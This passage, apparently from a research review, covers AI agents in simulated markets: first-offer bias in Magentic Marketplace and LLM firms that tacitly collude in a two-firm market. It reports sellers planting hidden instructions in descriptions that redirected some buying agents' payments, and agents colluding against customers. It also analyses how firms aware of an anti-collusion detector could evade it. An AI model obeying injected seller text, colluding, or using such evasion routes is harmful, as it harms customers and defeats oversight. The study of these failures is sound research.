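The factory in the game can also brew any amount. When capacity is limited and a factory has several customers, those customers have a reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose a factory has 100 cases and divides them in proportion to orders from two retailers that each need 80. If both order 80, each gets 50. If one orders 160 and the other orders 80, the first gets about 67. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, and the factory receives orders for 320 cases when the retailers need only 160. Sharing accurate data on customer demand would expose the exaggeration, but the retailers would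 have a reason to withhold or falsify that data. This problem did not arise for Long and colleagues' coordinator, which had access to the true figures.

The players also do not negotiate prices. In a real chain, a temporary discount can lead buyers to stock up and then order nothing for weeks, even when their own customers' demand is steady. An agent that negotiates a bulk discount could lower its own purchase price while worsening the swings in orders further up the chain.

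## Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market for buying and selling agents

Each firm in the beer game has one supplier, but buyers in most markets have to find a seller and choose between offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation of this process that Microsoft Research released in October 2025. In the simulation, an AI agent represents each customer and each business. The paper's best-known finding is that buying agents nearly always accept the first offer they receive.

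### How the market works

An assistant agent acts for each customer and a service agent for each business. Central software keeps the list of businesses, passes on messages and records payments. The assistant searches the list and gets back names and short descriptions. It then writes to the businesses it chooses and asks about anything the descriptions leave out, such as prices or parking. A service agent can answer in ordinary language or send an order proposal, which is a formal offer with items, quantities and prices. The assistant accepts a proposal by paying. Businesses can't search for customers and have to wait for an assistant to contact them.

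A program invents each customer by choosing one to three items to buy and one or two required amenities, which a language model turns into a request. For example, one customer wants a crispy flautas plate from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The assistant's stakeholder model consists of this request and the average price of the items. The service agent's stakeholder model consists of the business's menu, prices and amenities. The program creates three businesses for each customer's order. All three sell the requested items, at different prices and alongside other dishes, but only some have the required amenities. A second version of the market replaces Mexican restaurants with building contractors.

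The customer's gain from a purchase is:

gain = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes every required item and amenity, and 0 otherwise. The value is set at twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, the right restaurant is worth $22 to the customer, who gains $12 by paying $10. A customer who pays $10 for the same plate at a restaurant without live music loses $10. At average prices, one wrong order cancels out one right order. Consumer welfare is the sum of all customers' gains and losses. It leaves out the businesses' profits, so a lower price counts as an improvement.

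### Good search and realistic search

Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, in markets with either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses. They compared the agents with simple rules, such as buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes without checking its amenities.

GPT-4.1 came close to the highest possible welfare with "perfect search", where each assistant started with the three businesses that best matched its request and only had to question them and choose. In realistic search, assistants had to write their own queries and page through results ten at a time, and welfare fell. The leading companies' models still did better than the rule of always choosing the cheapest restaurant, which often meant buying a meal that didn't meet the request. They did better because they asked questions, which Bansal and colleagues expect to be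 the main benefit of markets with agents on both sides.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, welfare fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. According to *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the work, Claude Sonnet 4 often contacted businesses that did not sell what the customer wanted.

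Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to around a hundred businesses per customer, and its welfare fell from about 1,700 to 1,350, against a maximum of about 2,200. It must have rejected most unsuitable offers, because paying whoever answered first would have made nearly all its orders wrong and its welfare negative. Bansal and colleagues suggest that contacting many poor matches fills an agent's working memory and makes the earliest offers more likely to be bad, but they did not test this explanation.

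Some businesses in the simulation also used manipulative descriptions, with fake awards, false claims of popularity, alarming claims about competitors or hidden instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the dishonest business when its description contained instructions. The milder tricks still work on newer models. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a claim such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered every tested model's accuracy in a shopping task by 18.5 to 24.5 points.

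### The first offer wins

Bansal and colleagues tested for position bias, a preference for a particular place in a list, by putting three identical businesses in different positions in the search results. The leading models chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the restaurant listed last 57.1% of the time.

The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Microsoft gives these shares of accepted proposals, in percent:

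| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3 | 0 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80 | 13.3 | 6.7 |

The least biased result was GPT-4.1's with contractors, where it took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. That ratio is uncertain because all these shares are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 choices per model. With 15 choices, the ratio can't exceed 14 unless the model never takes the third proposal.

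The comparison with quality also goes further than the experiment supports. Bansal and colleagues do not report that the later proposals were better, and their formula has no measure of quality beyond fit. If three offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which each consumer places the same value on any product that meets their needs and pays a search cost for every product they check. It can then be sensible to stop at the first product that fits. But messages between agents cost very little, and the businesses in Magentic Marketplace charge different prices, so an agent that never waits will miss some savings. A better experiment would make the third offer cheaper by $1, then $2 and so on, and record the discount at which agents start to choose it, which would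 measure the advantage of being first in dollars.

The results for list position also differ from those in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025), which found strong position biases in leading models choosing products in an online shop. The biases varied between models and remained when the researchers replaced the web page with plain text. The results may differ because the agent in the shop buys straight from the list, while the agent in Magentic Marketplace only uses it to decide which businesses to write to. An assistant that writes to all three businesses has no need to favour one until the offers come in.

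### What sellers would do about it

Suppose two caterers compete for 100 orders a month, and each spends $8 to make a meal. One replies in a second and charges $13 for a meal that customers value at $22. The other takes ten seconds and charges $12 for a better meal, which customers value at $25. If the customers' assistants compare the offers, the slower caterer gets every order, but if 90% of assistants take the first offer they receive, the faster caterer gets 90 orders.

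| | Assistants compare | 90% take the first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Fast caterer's profit | $0 | $450 |
| Slow caterer's profit | $400 | $40 |
| Customers' total gain | $1,300 | $940 |
| Total surplus | $1,700 | $1,430 |

The slow caterer has $200 a month to invest. Improving the food would bring no new orders, since the few assistants that compare caterers already choose it. Software that replies in half a second would bring 90 more orders, worth $360. The fast caterer could save $2 a meal on ingredients and lose no customers as long as the meal still met the request. Once it lost its lead in speed, it would need to reply in a quarter of a second to regain it. Both caterers would therefore have a reason to spend on speed but not on food.

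Reviews and repeat orders would restore some of the reward for quality, but the simulated market had neither. Its sellers also could not learn to reply faster, so the race to reply first is only a prediction from the agents' behaviour.

### Rules that would make agents compare

Bansal and colleagues conclude that markets need better rules, but they tested none. The simplest proposal is to collect offers for a fixed period and show them to the assistant together, so that replying in one second would be no better than replying in ten. Financial exchanges can similarly use batch auctions, where all orders from an interval trade at once. In the theoretical model in *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), priority within a batch is random rather than based on arrival time.

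The right length for the period depends on the purchase. A customer can wait a day for quotes on a new roof but not for lunch. A very short period would shut out any business where a person has to check the diary before making an offer. Sellers would also have to keep their offers open until the deadline.

Offers should probably stay hidden from other sellers in the meantime. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes trading agents that could see each other's prices, and the first price posted anchored later ones. A high opening offer from a fast seller could therefore keep the others' prices up. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models as sellers making sealed bids. Even the best earned less than a third of the profit possible with hindsight, so sellers may price poorly when offers are hidden. The experiment did not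 examine how language models choose between bids as buyers.

When an assistant collects offers, it sees them as a list, and position bias could then determine its choice. Shuffling the list is a common remedy, which researchers have tested on systems that recommend products. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes RecRanker, which shuffles the options during training and keeps the answers that stay the same in any order. Shuffling remains a proposal for marketplaces, and it would not be enough on its own. If assistants always took the top offer from a shuffled pair, each caterer in the example would get about 50 orders, regardless of how fast it replied or how good its food was.

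Requiring a minimum number of offers, which has also only been proposed, would stop an assistant from paying too early. With a minimum of three, the assistant could still wait and then take the first offer, and one business could register under three names to fill the quota. The minimum should be small, since several models did much worse with long lists.

Some evidence supports training the agent. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a selling agent faced three buyers who opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. Before training, the agent pursued the highest bidder and ignored the others, one of whom could have paid $40.11. After training, it quoted all three its list price of $34.99 before settling on one. These are sample transcripts of a selling agent, so they only suggest that a buying agent could learn the same habit.

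Instructions seem to help less. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tested newer models as buyers bargaining with a single seller. The models almost always reached a deal, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash ended near the worst price their user would accept. Telling GPT-5.4 to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised its score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the test has only one seller, it can't show whether newer models still take the first of several offers.

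For simple orders, ordinary software could compare the proposals. Proposals in Magentic Marketplace already list items and prices in a fixed format. If they also had to list amenities, a program could pick the cheapest one that fits the request, which is how Bansal and colleagues define the best possible choice. The language model would still interpret the request and question the businesses. This is another suggestion, and it would need some penalty for businesses that claim amenities they don't have.

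### Platforms and sellers that learn

All these rules assume that the platform wants customers to get good deals. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a platform that earns more when sellers pay for prominence. The platform chose how much weight its ranking gave to quality and to sellers' payments, which products got a badge, and whether to add a decoy to make another product look better. Six sellers chose how much to pay and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to shopping agents. The platform and the sellers did not communicate, and both used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns.

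Affonso measured consumer surplus as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, averaged over 100 simulations of 20,000 rounds.

| Who learned | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (ranking by quality) | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Adding the two separate effects gives a loss of 17.4%, less than half the loss when both learned. When the ranking depended on quality, the best sellers had the highest margins and could spend the most on their descriptions, so tailoring helped good products, but when it depended on payments, poor products could buy the top places. Affonso calls the combined effect vertical tacit collusion. Neither side has anything to gain by stopping, whereas rival sellers that collude have to resist undercutting each other.

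He concludes that the platform's ranking works like a switch, because sellers' learning helped consumers when payments made up as much as 67% of the ranking but greatly harmed them at 100%. He tested nothing in between, so the change may be more gradual. Position bias alone produced a loss of 29.4%, which makes it the most promising thing to fix. Human checks gave limited protection, as a loss of 15.1% remained when consumers overrode half of the agent's recommendations.

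The shopping agent in this simulation is a formula, not a language model. It gives each product a score and chooses higher scores more often:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses for position, badges and tailored descriptions

The position bonus is 1.30 for first place. Affonso based it on results from Allouah and colleagues' test environment, where Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of the listings 77% of the time. But quality and price together separate the best and worst products by only about 0.05 points. Without bonuses, this agent would choose the best product 17% of the time and the worst 16%, and average surplus would be about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 consumers got when both sides exploited the agent. The bonuses help consumers in the starting market because the platform uses them to steer an almost indifferent agent to the best product. The 37.1% therefore shows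 how much such an agent depends on an honest ranking, and it would probably be smaller for an agent more sensitive to differences between products. When Affonso tripled the weight on quality, the extra loss from both sides learning together fell from 19.7 to 10.6 percentage points.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, used language models for all the parties and found a milder reaction. Their simulated market has six car rental firms that charge a daily rate, a refuelling fee and a pre-selected extra that renters can cancel online. Renters without help cancelled the extra in time on 36% of rentals, and assistants with authority to act raised this to 97%. Assistants saved their users $13.70 per day when the firms kept their prices fixed. When the firms could respond, they raised the daily rate and cut the fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. Across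 30 simulated markets, spending by people without assistants changed by only $0.40, which is indistinguishable from zero, although economic theory predicts that they will pay more because of the higher rate. A static market like Magentic Marketplace would have shown only the $13.70 saving, because it leaves out the firms' response.

### What invented customers leave out

Every customer in Magentic Marketplace knows what they want and puts all of it in the request, so the stakeholder model is complete by design. Any welfare loss therefore comes from poor search or the agent's mistakes. The simulation can't produce errors like the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal, which came from a gap in the agent's brief.

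Its customers don't compromise either. A real person might happily eat the flautas without live music, but the formula gives that meal no value. The customers' preferences are also fixed, so the simulation can't capture how people change their minds when they see what is available, or how an assistant may influence what they want.

The size of the losses depends on the assumption that a suitable order is worth twice its average price. Under that assumption, if a model always pays the average price and its share of correct orders falls from 90% to 75%, its welfare falls by 37.5%. If a suitable order were worth three times the average price, the same mistakes would lower welfare by 26%. The ranking of models that pay similar prices would stay the same, but figures such as the 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 are not estimates of what real customers would lose.

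Newer simulations are becoming more realistic in some respects. *BazaarBench* (2026) stocks its market with items from a public sample of 20,367 eBay listings and lets 100 agents both buy and sell for 30 simulated days, so earlier deals can affect later ones. Its users are still synthetic. A marketplace could test with real customers whether people lose money when an assistant takes the first offer. It would hold back the offers for a random half of its customers, release them together, and compare prices, cancellations and repeat orders with those of the other half.

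## Fines and public rules against collusion in a simulated two-firm market

Sellers can often earn more by not competing, and language models can stop competing without an agreement. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two models run firms that could both make the same two products, and the firms often ended up with one product each. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of market to test whether enforced fines prevent this better than a written ban.

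### How two firms divide a market

Each round, both firms decide how much of products A and B to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product is

price = 100 − Q/2,

where Q is the number of units the two firms make together. Firm 1 can make A for $40 and B for $50 a unit. Firm 2 has the opposite costs.

If the firms compete, each chooses its best quantity given what the other makes. This is 60 units minus half its rival's output for the lower-cost firm, and 50 units minus half its rival's output for the higher-cost firm. Both hold when the firms make 46.7 and 26.7 units. The price is then $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round from its two products.

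If each firm makes only the product that costs it less to make, it earns the most, $1,800, by selling 60 units at $70 each. Dividing the market therefore raises each firm's profit by about $356 a round. Together the firms gain $711, and their customers lose $889.

Either firm could cheat on this arrangement by making 20 units of its rival's product, which would earn it an extra $200 that round. But if the rival retaliated and both went back to competing, the cheating firm would lose $356 in every later round.

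Lin and colleagues' agents could not communicate and did not know how many rounds they would play, but they saw the results of the last 15 rounds and kept notes for themselves. In one run with GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single seller, and customers' gains fell to 73% of the competitive level. The firms also divided the market when their costs differed by only $1. An earlier version of the study used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the low-cost firm took over its product in all ten runs where costs differed.

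Nobody told the agents to collude, but their prompt included the hint that making very little of a product, or none, could be justified if this raised profits. The study therefore doesn't show that models would think of dropping a product without that hint.

Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a product they had given up, and infer that the agents feared retaliation. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, show why this inference needs testing. They copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two markets. Of the nine prompted models they tested this way in a pricing market, only one punished the cut. Others kept prices high by following fixed rules that ignored the rival. One small untrained model charged far more than a monopolist would and earned only 13% of the competitive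 profit. Fining that model's owner would make little sense, since the owner already earns far less than it would by competing and needs a better agent.

### What the experiment counts as collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use two measures of how far the firms have divided the market. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by its average output. It is 0.27 under competition and 1 when the firm makes only one product. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for one product. It is about 0.54 (0.64² + 0.36²) under competition, where the shares are 64% and 36%, and 1 when there is a single seller.

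They then calculate how far each measure exceeds its competitive value:

excess = (observed − competitive) / competitive

Complete division gives an excess of 2.67 for specialisation and 0.86 for concentration. Each run receives a tier from 0 to 4, and it is enough for one of the two measures to pass the threshold:

| Tier | Specialisation excess | Concentration excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no evidence | 0 or less (both needed) | 0 or less (both needed) |
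| 1, mild | above 0 | above 0 |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 | above 0.15 |
| 3, strong | above 0.75 | above 0.50 |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 | above 0.80 |

A run can also reach tier 3 or 4 through a combination of somewhat lower values.

The lower tiers are very sensitive. A firm that moves just 2.5 units from its weaker product to its stronger one is already at the edge of "moderate" collusion. More seriously, the tiers ignore prices. The table below shows four ways in which both firms could behave:

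| Output of cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit per firm | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (competition) | $63.33 | $1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | $70.00 | $1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | $57.50 | $1,438 | 4 |
| 35 and 20 | $72.50 | $1,588 | 0 |

The split of 80 and 5 counts as severe collusion, although customers pay less and the firms earn slightly less than under competition. *Institutional AI* reports that Lin and colleagues' original agents often settled on roughly this split. Customers pay more under the split of 35 and 20 than when the firms divide the market completely, yet that split counts as no collusion. Lin and colleagues' revised study also measures customers' gains, which would distinguish these cases. It found that many models divided the market but only a few restricted output enough to harm customers.

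The profits in *Institutional AI* also suggest that the firms were far from a perfect cartel. Without any rules against collusion, the two firms earned a combined average of $79,829 per run, which is what they would have earned by competing for 27.6 rounds. One published notice to a firm dates from round 25, so at least some runs lasted that long. If all runs lasted 25 rounds, the firms earned about 11% more than by competing, while complete market division would have earned them 25% more. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or longer, the firms earned less than they would have by competing.

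### From rule file to fine

The researchers compared three conditions. In the first, the agents simply maximised profit. In the second, each prompt included a written ban on collusion, market division and output restriction. In the third, a governance layer imposed penalties.

This layer starts with a public rule file, which the system issues before the first round and cannot change during the run. The file lists every status a firm can have and every permitted change between statuses, and it sets the fines and the conditions for returning to good standing. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, reveals any later change.

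Each rule specifies who it applies to, what they must do, when it applies and what happens if they break it. For example, one rule requires a firm to choose its quantities independently. If the detector finds evidence of collusion, the firm's status changes from active to warning.

The detector is an ordinary program with no language model in it. It looks for four signs in the public market data:

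- both firms change their output sharply in the same direction
- the firms' quantities stay very similar for several rounds
- one firm dominates a product
- a firm concentrates on one product

The detector opens a case if the evidence passes fixed thresholds. Another program selects a penalty, and a controller applies it only if the rule file permits it. The controller then records the evidence, the rule and the change of status in a log that it can add to but not edit. Anyone with the log and the rule file can later check each decision.

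Penalties begin with a warning, which costs nothing. Fines then take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm that persists can be suspended, for example for five rounds, and earns nothing during that time. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can gain credits for consecutive rounds of good behaviour and use them to lower its fine rate.

The system never rewrites the agents' decisions, so they can still choose any quantities. But each round, both firms' prompts include a notice of their current status, any penalties and what they must do to recover.

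Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace this design to earlier research on software agents. In 1995, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed "social laws" that designers would impose on a society of agents. From around 2001, Esteva and others developed electronic institutions, which define the roles agents can take, the messages they can send and the order of each interaction, regardless of how the agents are programmed. A system called AMELI later ran such institutions as software. An electronic auction house can block a bid that arrives after closing time, which is simpler and surer than punishing it. Collusion is harder to block because making 60 units of A is a legal decision.

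### How large the penalty must be

Let Δπ be a firm's gain per round from collusion, p the probability that it leads to a penalty, and S the size of the penalty. A firm that competes earns its competitive profit, while a firm that colludes earns Δπ more but expects to lose p × S. Collusion doesn't pay if

pS ≥ Δπ.

If a firm gains $356 by colluding and the chance of a penalty is 25%, the penalty must be at least 356/0.25, or about $1,422, to deter it. A fine of 35% of the collusive profit would be $630, which would deter a firm only if the chance of a fine were at least 56%. A fine of 75% of profit would need a 26% chance, and a fine of 100% would need a 20% chance. A five-round suspension costs a firm $7,222 in competitive profit, so a 5% chance of suspension would be enough to deter it.

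It matters which period the probability covers. If the firm faces a 25% chance of a penalty in every round, it colludes for four rounds on average before the penalty and gains about 4 × $356 = $1,422, the amount the penalty takes away. The condition therefore holds even though the gain builds up over time.

But *Institutional AI* defines the probability per monitoring window and the gain per round. If a window lasts five rounds, the firm gains $1,778 before it faces a single 25% chance of a penalty. The penalty would then have to be $7,111. With a penalty of $1,422, the firm would expect to lose $356 and would come out $1,422 ahead. For a window of w rounds, the condition should be

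pS ≥ w × Δπ.

In runs with at least one penalty, the first penalty took effect around round five on average, and the first step is a warning with no fine. One published notice from round 5 placed a firm under review until round 11. If two firms divided the market for four rounds, received such a warning and then competed until it expired, each could gain $1,422 every 11 rounds without paying anything. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list such cycles among the loopholes that further work should test. A rule that counted warnings over a longer period, or also fined the firm for the earlier rounds, would close this loophole.

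### What changed under enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition 90 times, with 15 runs for each of six combinations of models. Three combinations paired a model with a copy of itself, and the other three paired models from different companies. They chose the fines and credits in earlier trials and fixed them before these runs.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
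|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Joint profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforced rules lowered the average tier for all six combinations. If the rules had made no difference, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. The written ban had no reliable effect overall, and its effect depended on the model. The average tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. With enforced rules, the averages were 1.53 for Grok-4 Fast, 2.07 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.93 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are all inexpensive models that newer ones have since replaced.

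The result is strong evidence that firms stopped specialising, but weaker evidence that customers paid less. The fall in profits includes fines as well as lower earnings from the market, so it doesn't by itself show that customers gained, and the tiers don't record prices.

The system also penalised firms often, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines over the 90 runs, or more than eight penalties per run. It suspended firms 12 times and rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious behaviour had not lasted long enough. Software can do this at almost no cost. If real companies had to pay, each fine could lead to a dispute, and someone would have to examine the evidence.

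Suspension has another drawback when there are only two firms. The remaining firm would earn the most, $3,025 a round, by making 55 units of its cheaper product and 45 of the other and selling them at $72.50 and $77.50. Customers would pay more than they did when the firms had divided the market. The profit also gives a firm a reason to provoke or report its rival.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, but they report no false-alarm rate. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a penalty. Only nine runs had no penalty, so at least 34 of the 43 runs that ended with only mild collusion included one. The detector may have stopped collusion early in these runs, or it may have punished firms that were competing. To find out, the researchers could run the detector on firms programmed to produce competitive quantities, with some random variation, and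 count the penalties.

One of the detector's signals, similar output, looks especially likely to flag firms that are not colluding. Two competing firms with the same costs would produce exactly the same quantities, and the detector would treat this as suspicious. A sudden rise in demand would also make honest competitors increase output together.

### Did the agents respond to the fines?

Unlike the written ban, the enforced condition imposed fines and also gave each firm a status that changed from round to round, news of its rival's status, and practical advice. The notices advised firms to diversify across products, which lowers a firm's tier. An agent that followed this advice would improve its score even if the fines had no effect on it. The written ban was the same every round and also encouraged each firm to maximise its own profit.

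Two further conditions would separate these effects, one with the same notices but no fines collected, and one with fines deducted without explanation. If firms diversified equally well with notices alone, a regulator might need clear feedback more than heavy penalties. But the effect might fade once agents learned that the warnings had no consequences.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) comes close to the condition with unexplained fines. Two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Their prompt told them to avoid actions that undermine profitability, wording that had produced high prices in earlier research. Garra measured their prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

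| | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning that the market is monitored | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Unexplained deductions from profit | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The deductions grew with the amount a firm had overcharged and with the estimated chance that a regulator would notice. Agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear sign in their notes that they suspected a penalty. Towards the end of the runs, the deductions averaged less than 5% of profit. This suggests that financial penalties can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent isn't told about them.

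The warning also had some effect in Garra's test, whereas the ban in *Institutional AI* had no clear effect on average. The two studies used different models, markets and wording, and Garra calls the results exploratory because each combination of prompt and intervention had only seven runs. Prices were lowest with the third seller, but it changed the market by taking customers from the others. A regulator can encourage a new competitor to enter, but that is harder than adding a line to a prompt.

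In *Institutional AI*, the rules applied from the first round, so the firms never had time to divide the market before the rules took effect. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that most such interventions act on collusion as it forms, and studies what sustains it afterwards. An agent whose notes record 30 rounds of profitable market division might be slower to change than one that was warned after its first attempt.

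### Firms that know the detector

A public rule file lets firms see what they must do and lets outsiders check whether a penalty followed the rules. It also shows firms what the detector monitors. In the experiment, the notices listed the monitored categories, including specialisation and concentration.

The earlier split of 35 and 20 shows how firms could use this knowledge. Both firms make their products in the same proportions as under competition, but a quarter less of each. Specialisation and concentration don't change, while each firm gains $143 a round. If the firms cut their output gradually and at different times, they might also avoid triggering the signal for sudden changes in the same direction. The written ban prohibits restricting output, but none of the detector's four signals measures total output directly.

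The conditions for recovery could also allow some collusion. One of the tests for returning to good standing requires a concentration of 0.65 or less, which lets one firm keep 77% of a product's sales. If sales of both products were split this way, the firms could charge about $71 and each earn $222 more than by competing. The separate check on specialisation might detect this, since *Institutional AI*'s own tiers would class it as strong collusion.

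There is no evidence that the agents looked for such loopholes. They were prompted models in fairly short runs, and nobody trained them against the detector. Tran and Yu's results suggest that training could lead agents to find loopholes, but only within limits. Their small models learned whatever their training opponents rewarded, as long as the models readily tried it. The models hardly ever tried a costly price war, even when it would have been profitable, and learned to wage one only when the researchers forced it into their training. A firm that trained its agent would therefore be more likely to find an easy loophole, such as a slight cut in output, than a loophole that required several unusual moves in a row.

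Monitoring prices would close the loophole for restricted output, but the regulator would need to know the competitive price, which depends on the firms' costs.

### Finding the right payment without knowing the gain

The penalty of $1,422 also depends on costs. If both firms' costs were $50 for both products, each firm would gain only $139 a round from dividing the market, and a penalty of $556 would be enough at the same 25% chance. If the cheaper product cost $30 instead of $40, the gain would be $450 and the necessary penalty $1,800. A real regulator would have to ask the companies for their costs, and the companies have a reason to give misleading answers.

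Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, proposes a way for a principal to learn from an agent's behaviour how much it must pay to influence the agent's actions, which affect them both. The principal sees these actions but doesn't know how much the agent values each option. Before each action, the principal can offer a payment for choosing a particular option.

The smallest payment that works is the difference between the agent's best option and the one the principal wants:

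payment = value of the agent's best option − value of the desired option

These values include later consequences as well as the immediate reward. If a delivery agent values a fast, polluting route at 10 and a cleaner one at 7, it will switch for a payment of just over 3.

In the estimation phase, the principal finds this figure by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. It might offer 5 for a large batch of trips, and the agent usually takes the cleaner route. It then offers 2.5, which the agent usually refuses, and next 3.75, which the agent accepts. Each batch halves the range, so ten batches reduce a range of 10 to about 0.01. The principal repeats this for every action in every situation.

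In the next phase, the principal uses these payments to steer the agent. It can now get the agent to take almost any action, so it runs its own learning algorithm to find which actions produce the most welfare. Welfare here means the sum of the agent's and the principal's rewards, so the payments cancel out.

The guarantee is that the total shortfall from the best possible welfare over T episodes grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero as T grows. This can take a long time. If the total shortfall grows as T^0.8, the average is about 16% after 10,000 episodes and 6% after a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

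The result depends on two main assumptions. First, the agent learns well enough to keep its total loss from poor choices below a constant times T^κ, where κ is less than 1, whatever payments the principal offers. Second, every situation comes up often enough in each batch for the principal to see how the agent responds.

The principal chooses a batch length of about T^α and a precision of about T^−β. Helou requires κ < α < 1 and β/α < 1 − κ, but the proof seems to need a slightly stronger condition. It assumes that the agent loses a fixed amount with each wrong choice, but when the offer is very close to the threshold, the agent loses only about T^−β. The agent could therefore make more mistakes than the proof allows. Requiring κ + β < α would cover this. With κ = 0.5 and α = 0.8, β would have to be below 0.3 instead of 0.4, which would give the principal a less precise estimate.

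Helou's simulation does not test the two-phase mechanism because it leaves out the estimation phase. The simulated agent can travel fast and pollute heavily, travel more slowly, or take a costly detour that reduces pollution. A fixed subsidy for the detour raised welfare and lowered pollution, but Helou had set the subsidy to match the agent's known cost. A designer who did not know this cost would need the estimation phase.

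Applying the method to two colluding firms would require further changes. Helou's model has one agent, whereas each firm's gain from dividing the market depends on what the other firm does. The model also uses payments instead of fines, and paying firms to compete would reward them for threatening to collude. A regulator could search for the smallest effective fine by starting high and lowering it until the firms began to divide the market, but it would have to tolerate some collusion to find that limit. Patient firms could also compete until the fine was low and then collude. Helou's assumption about the agent's losses rules out prolonged behaviour of this kind, but real firms might find it profitable.

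### Leniency, audits and market design

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) examines which of the methods competition authorities use against human cartels could work for AI agents. One method, leniency, gives immunity to the first member that reports a cartel. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel, for which the European Commission fined other manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016. Cartel members can't fully trust each other under leniency because each knows that another may confess first.

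This could help with the problem of unknown gains, because the firms themselves would supply evidence. But two agents that drifted into selling separate products may have nothing to confess, since neither made an agreement and their notes may describe only sensible business decisions. A reward for reporting could also encourage false accusations, or lead firms to collude and take turns reporting each other.

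Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee that does not need a confession. The platform promises to protect the revenue of the first firm that cuts its price if its rivals then cut theirs to punish it. In the market above, a firm that returned to its rival's product would no longer need to fear retaliation. If the promise works, every firm cuts its price at once and the platform never has to pay. Like the threat of a fine, the promise helps only if the firms keep to separate products because they fear punishment. Tran and Yu's results suggest that with many prompted models, fear of punishment is not the reason.

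Random audits make it harder for an agent to behave well only when it expects scrutiny. Auditors can also replay a market from its records with one condition changed, as Tran and Yu did. No authority can do this with human managers. But auditors need access to the agents, including their exact models and prompts, which competing firms will rarely share voluntarily. Auditors may also find that a market is collusive without learning which agent or design choice caused it.

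Other methods change the market so that collusion is harder to sustain. An authority can limit what firms learn about each other, but this would achieve little with two firms and a known price formula. If the price of A is $70, total output must be 60 units, so a firm that made 60 knows that its rival made none. With many firms, a firm could not tell from the price which rival had cheated.

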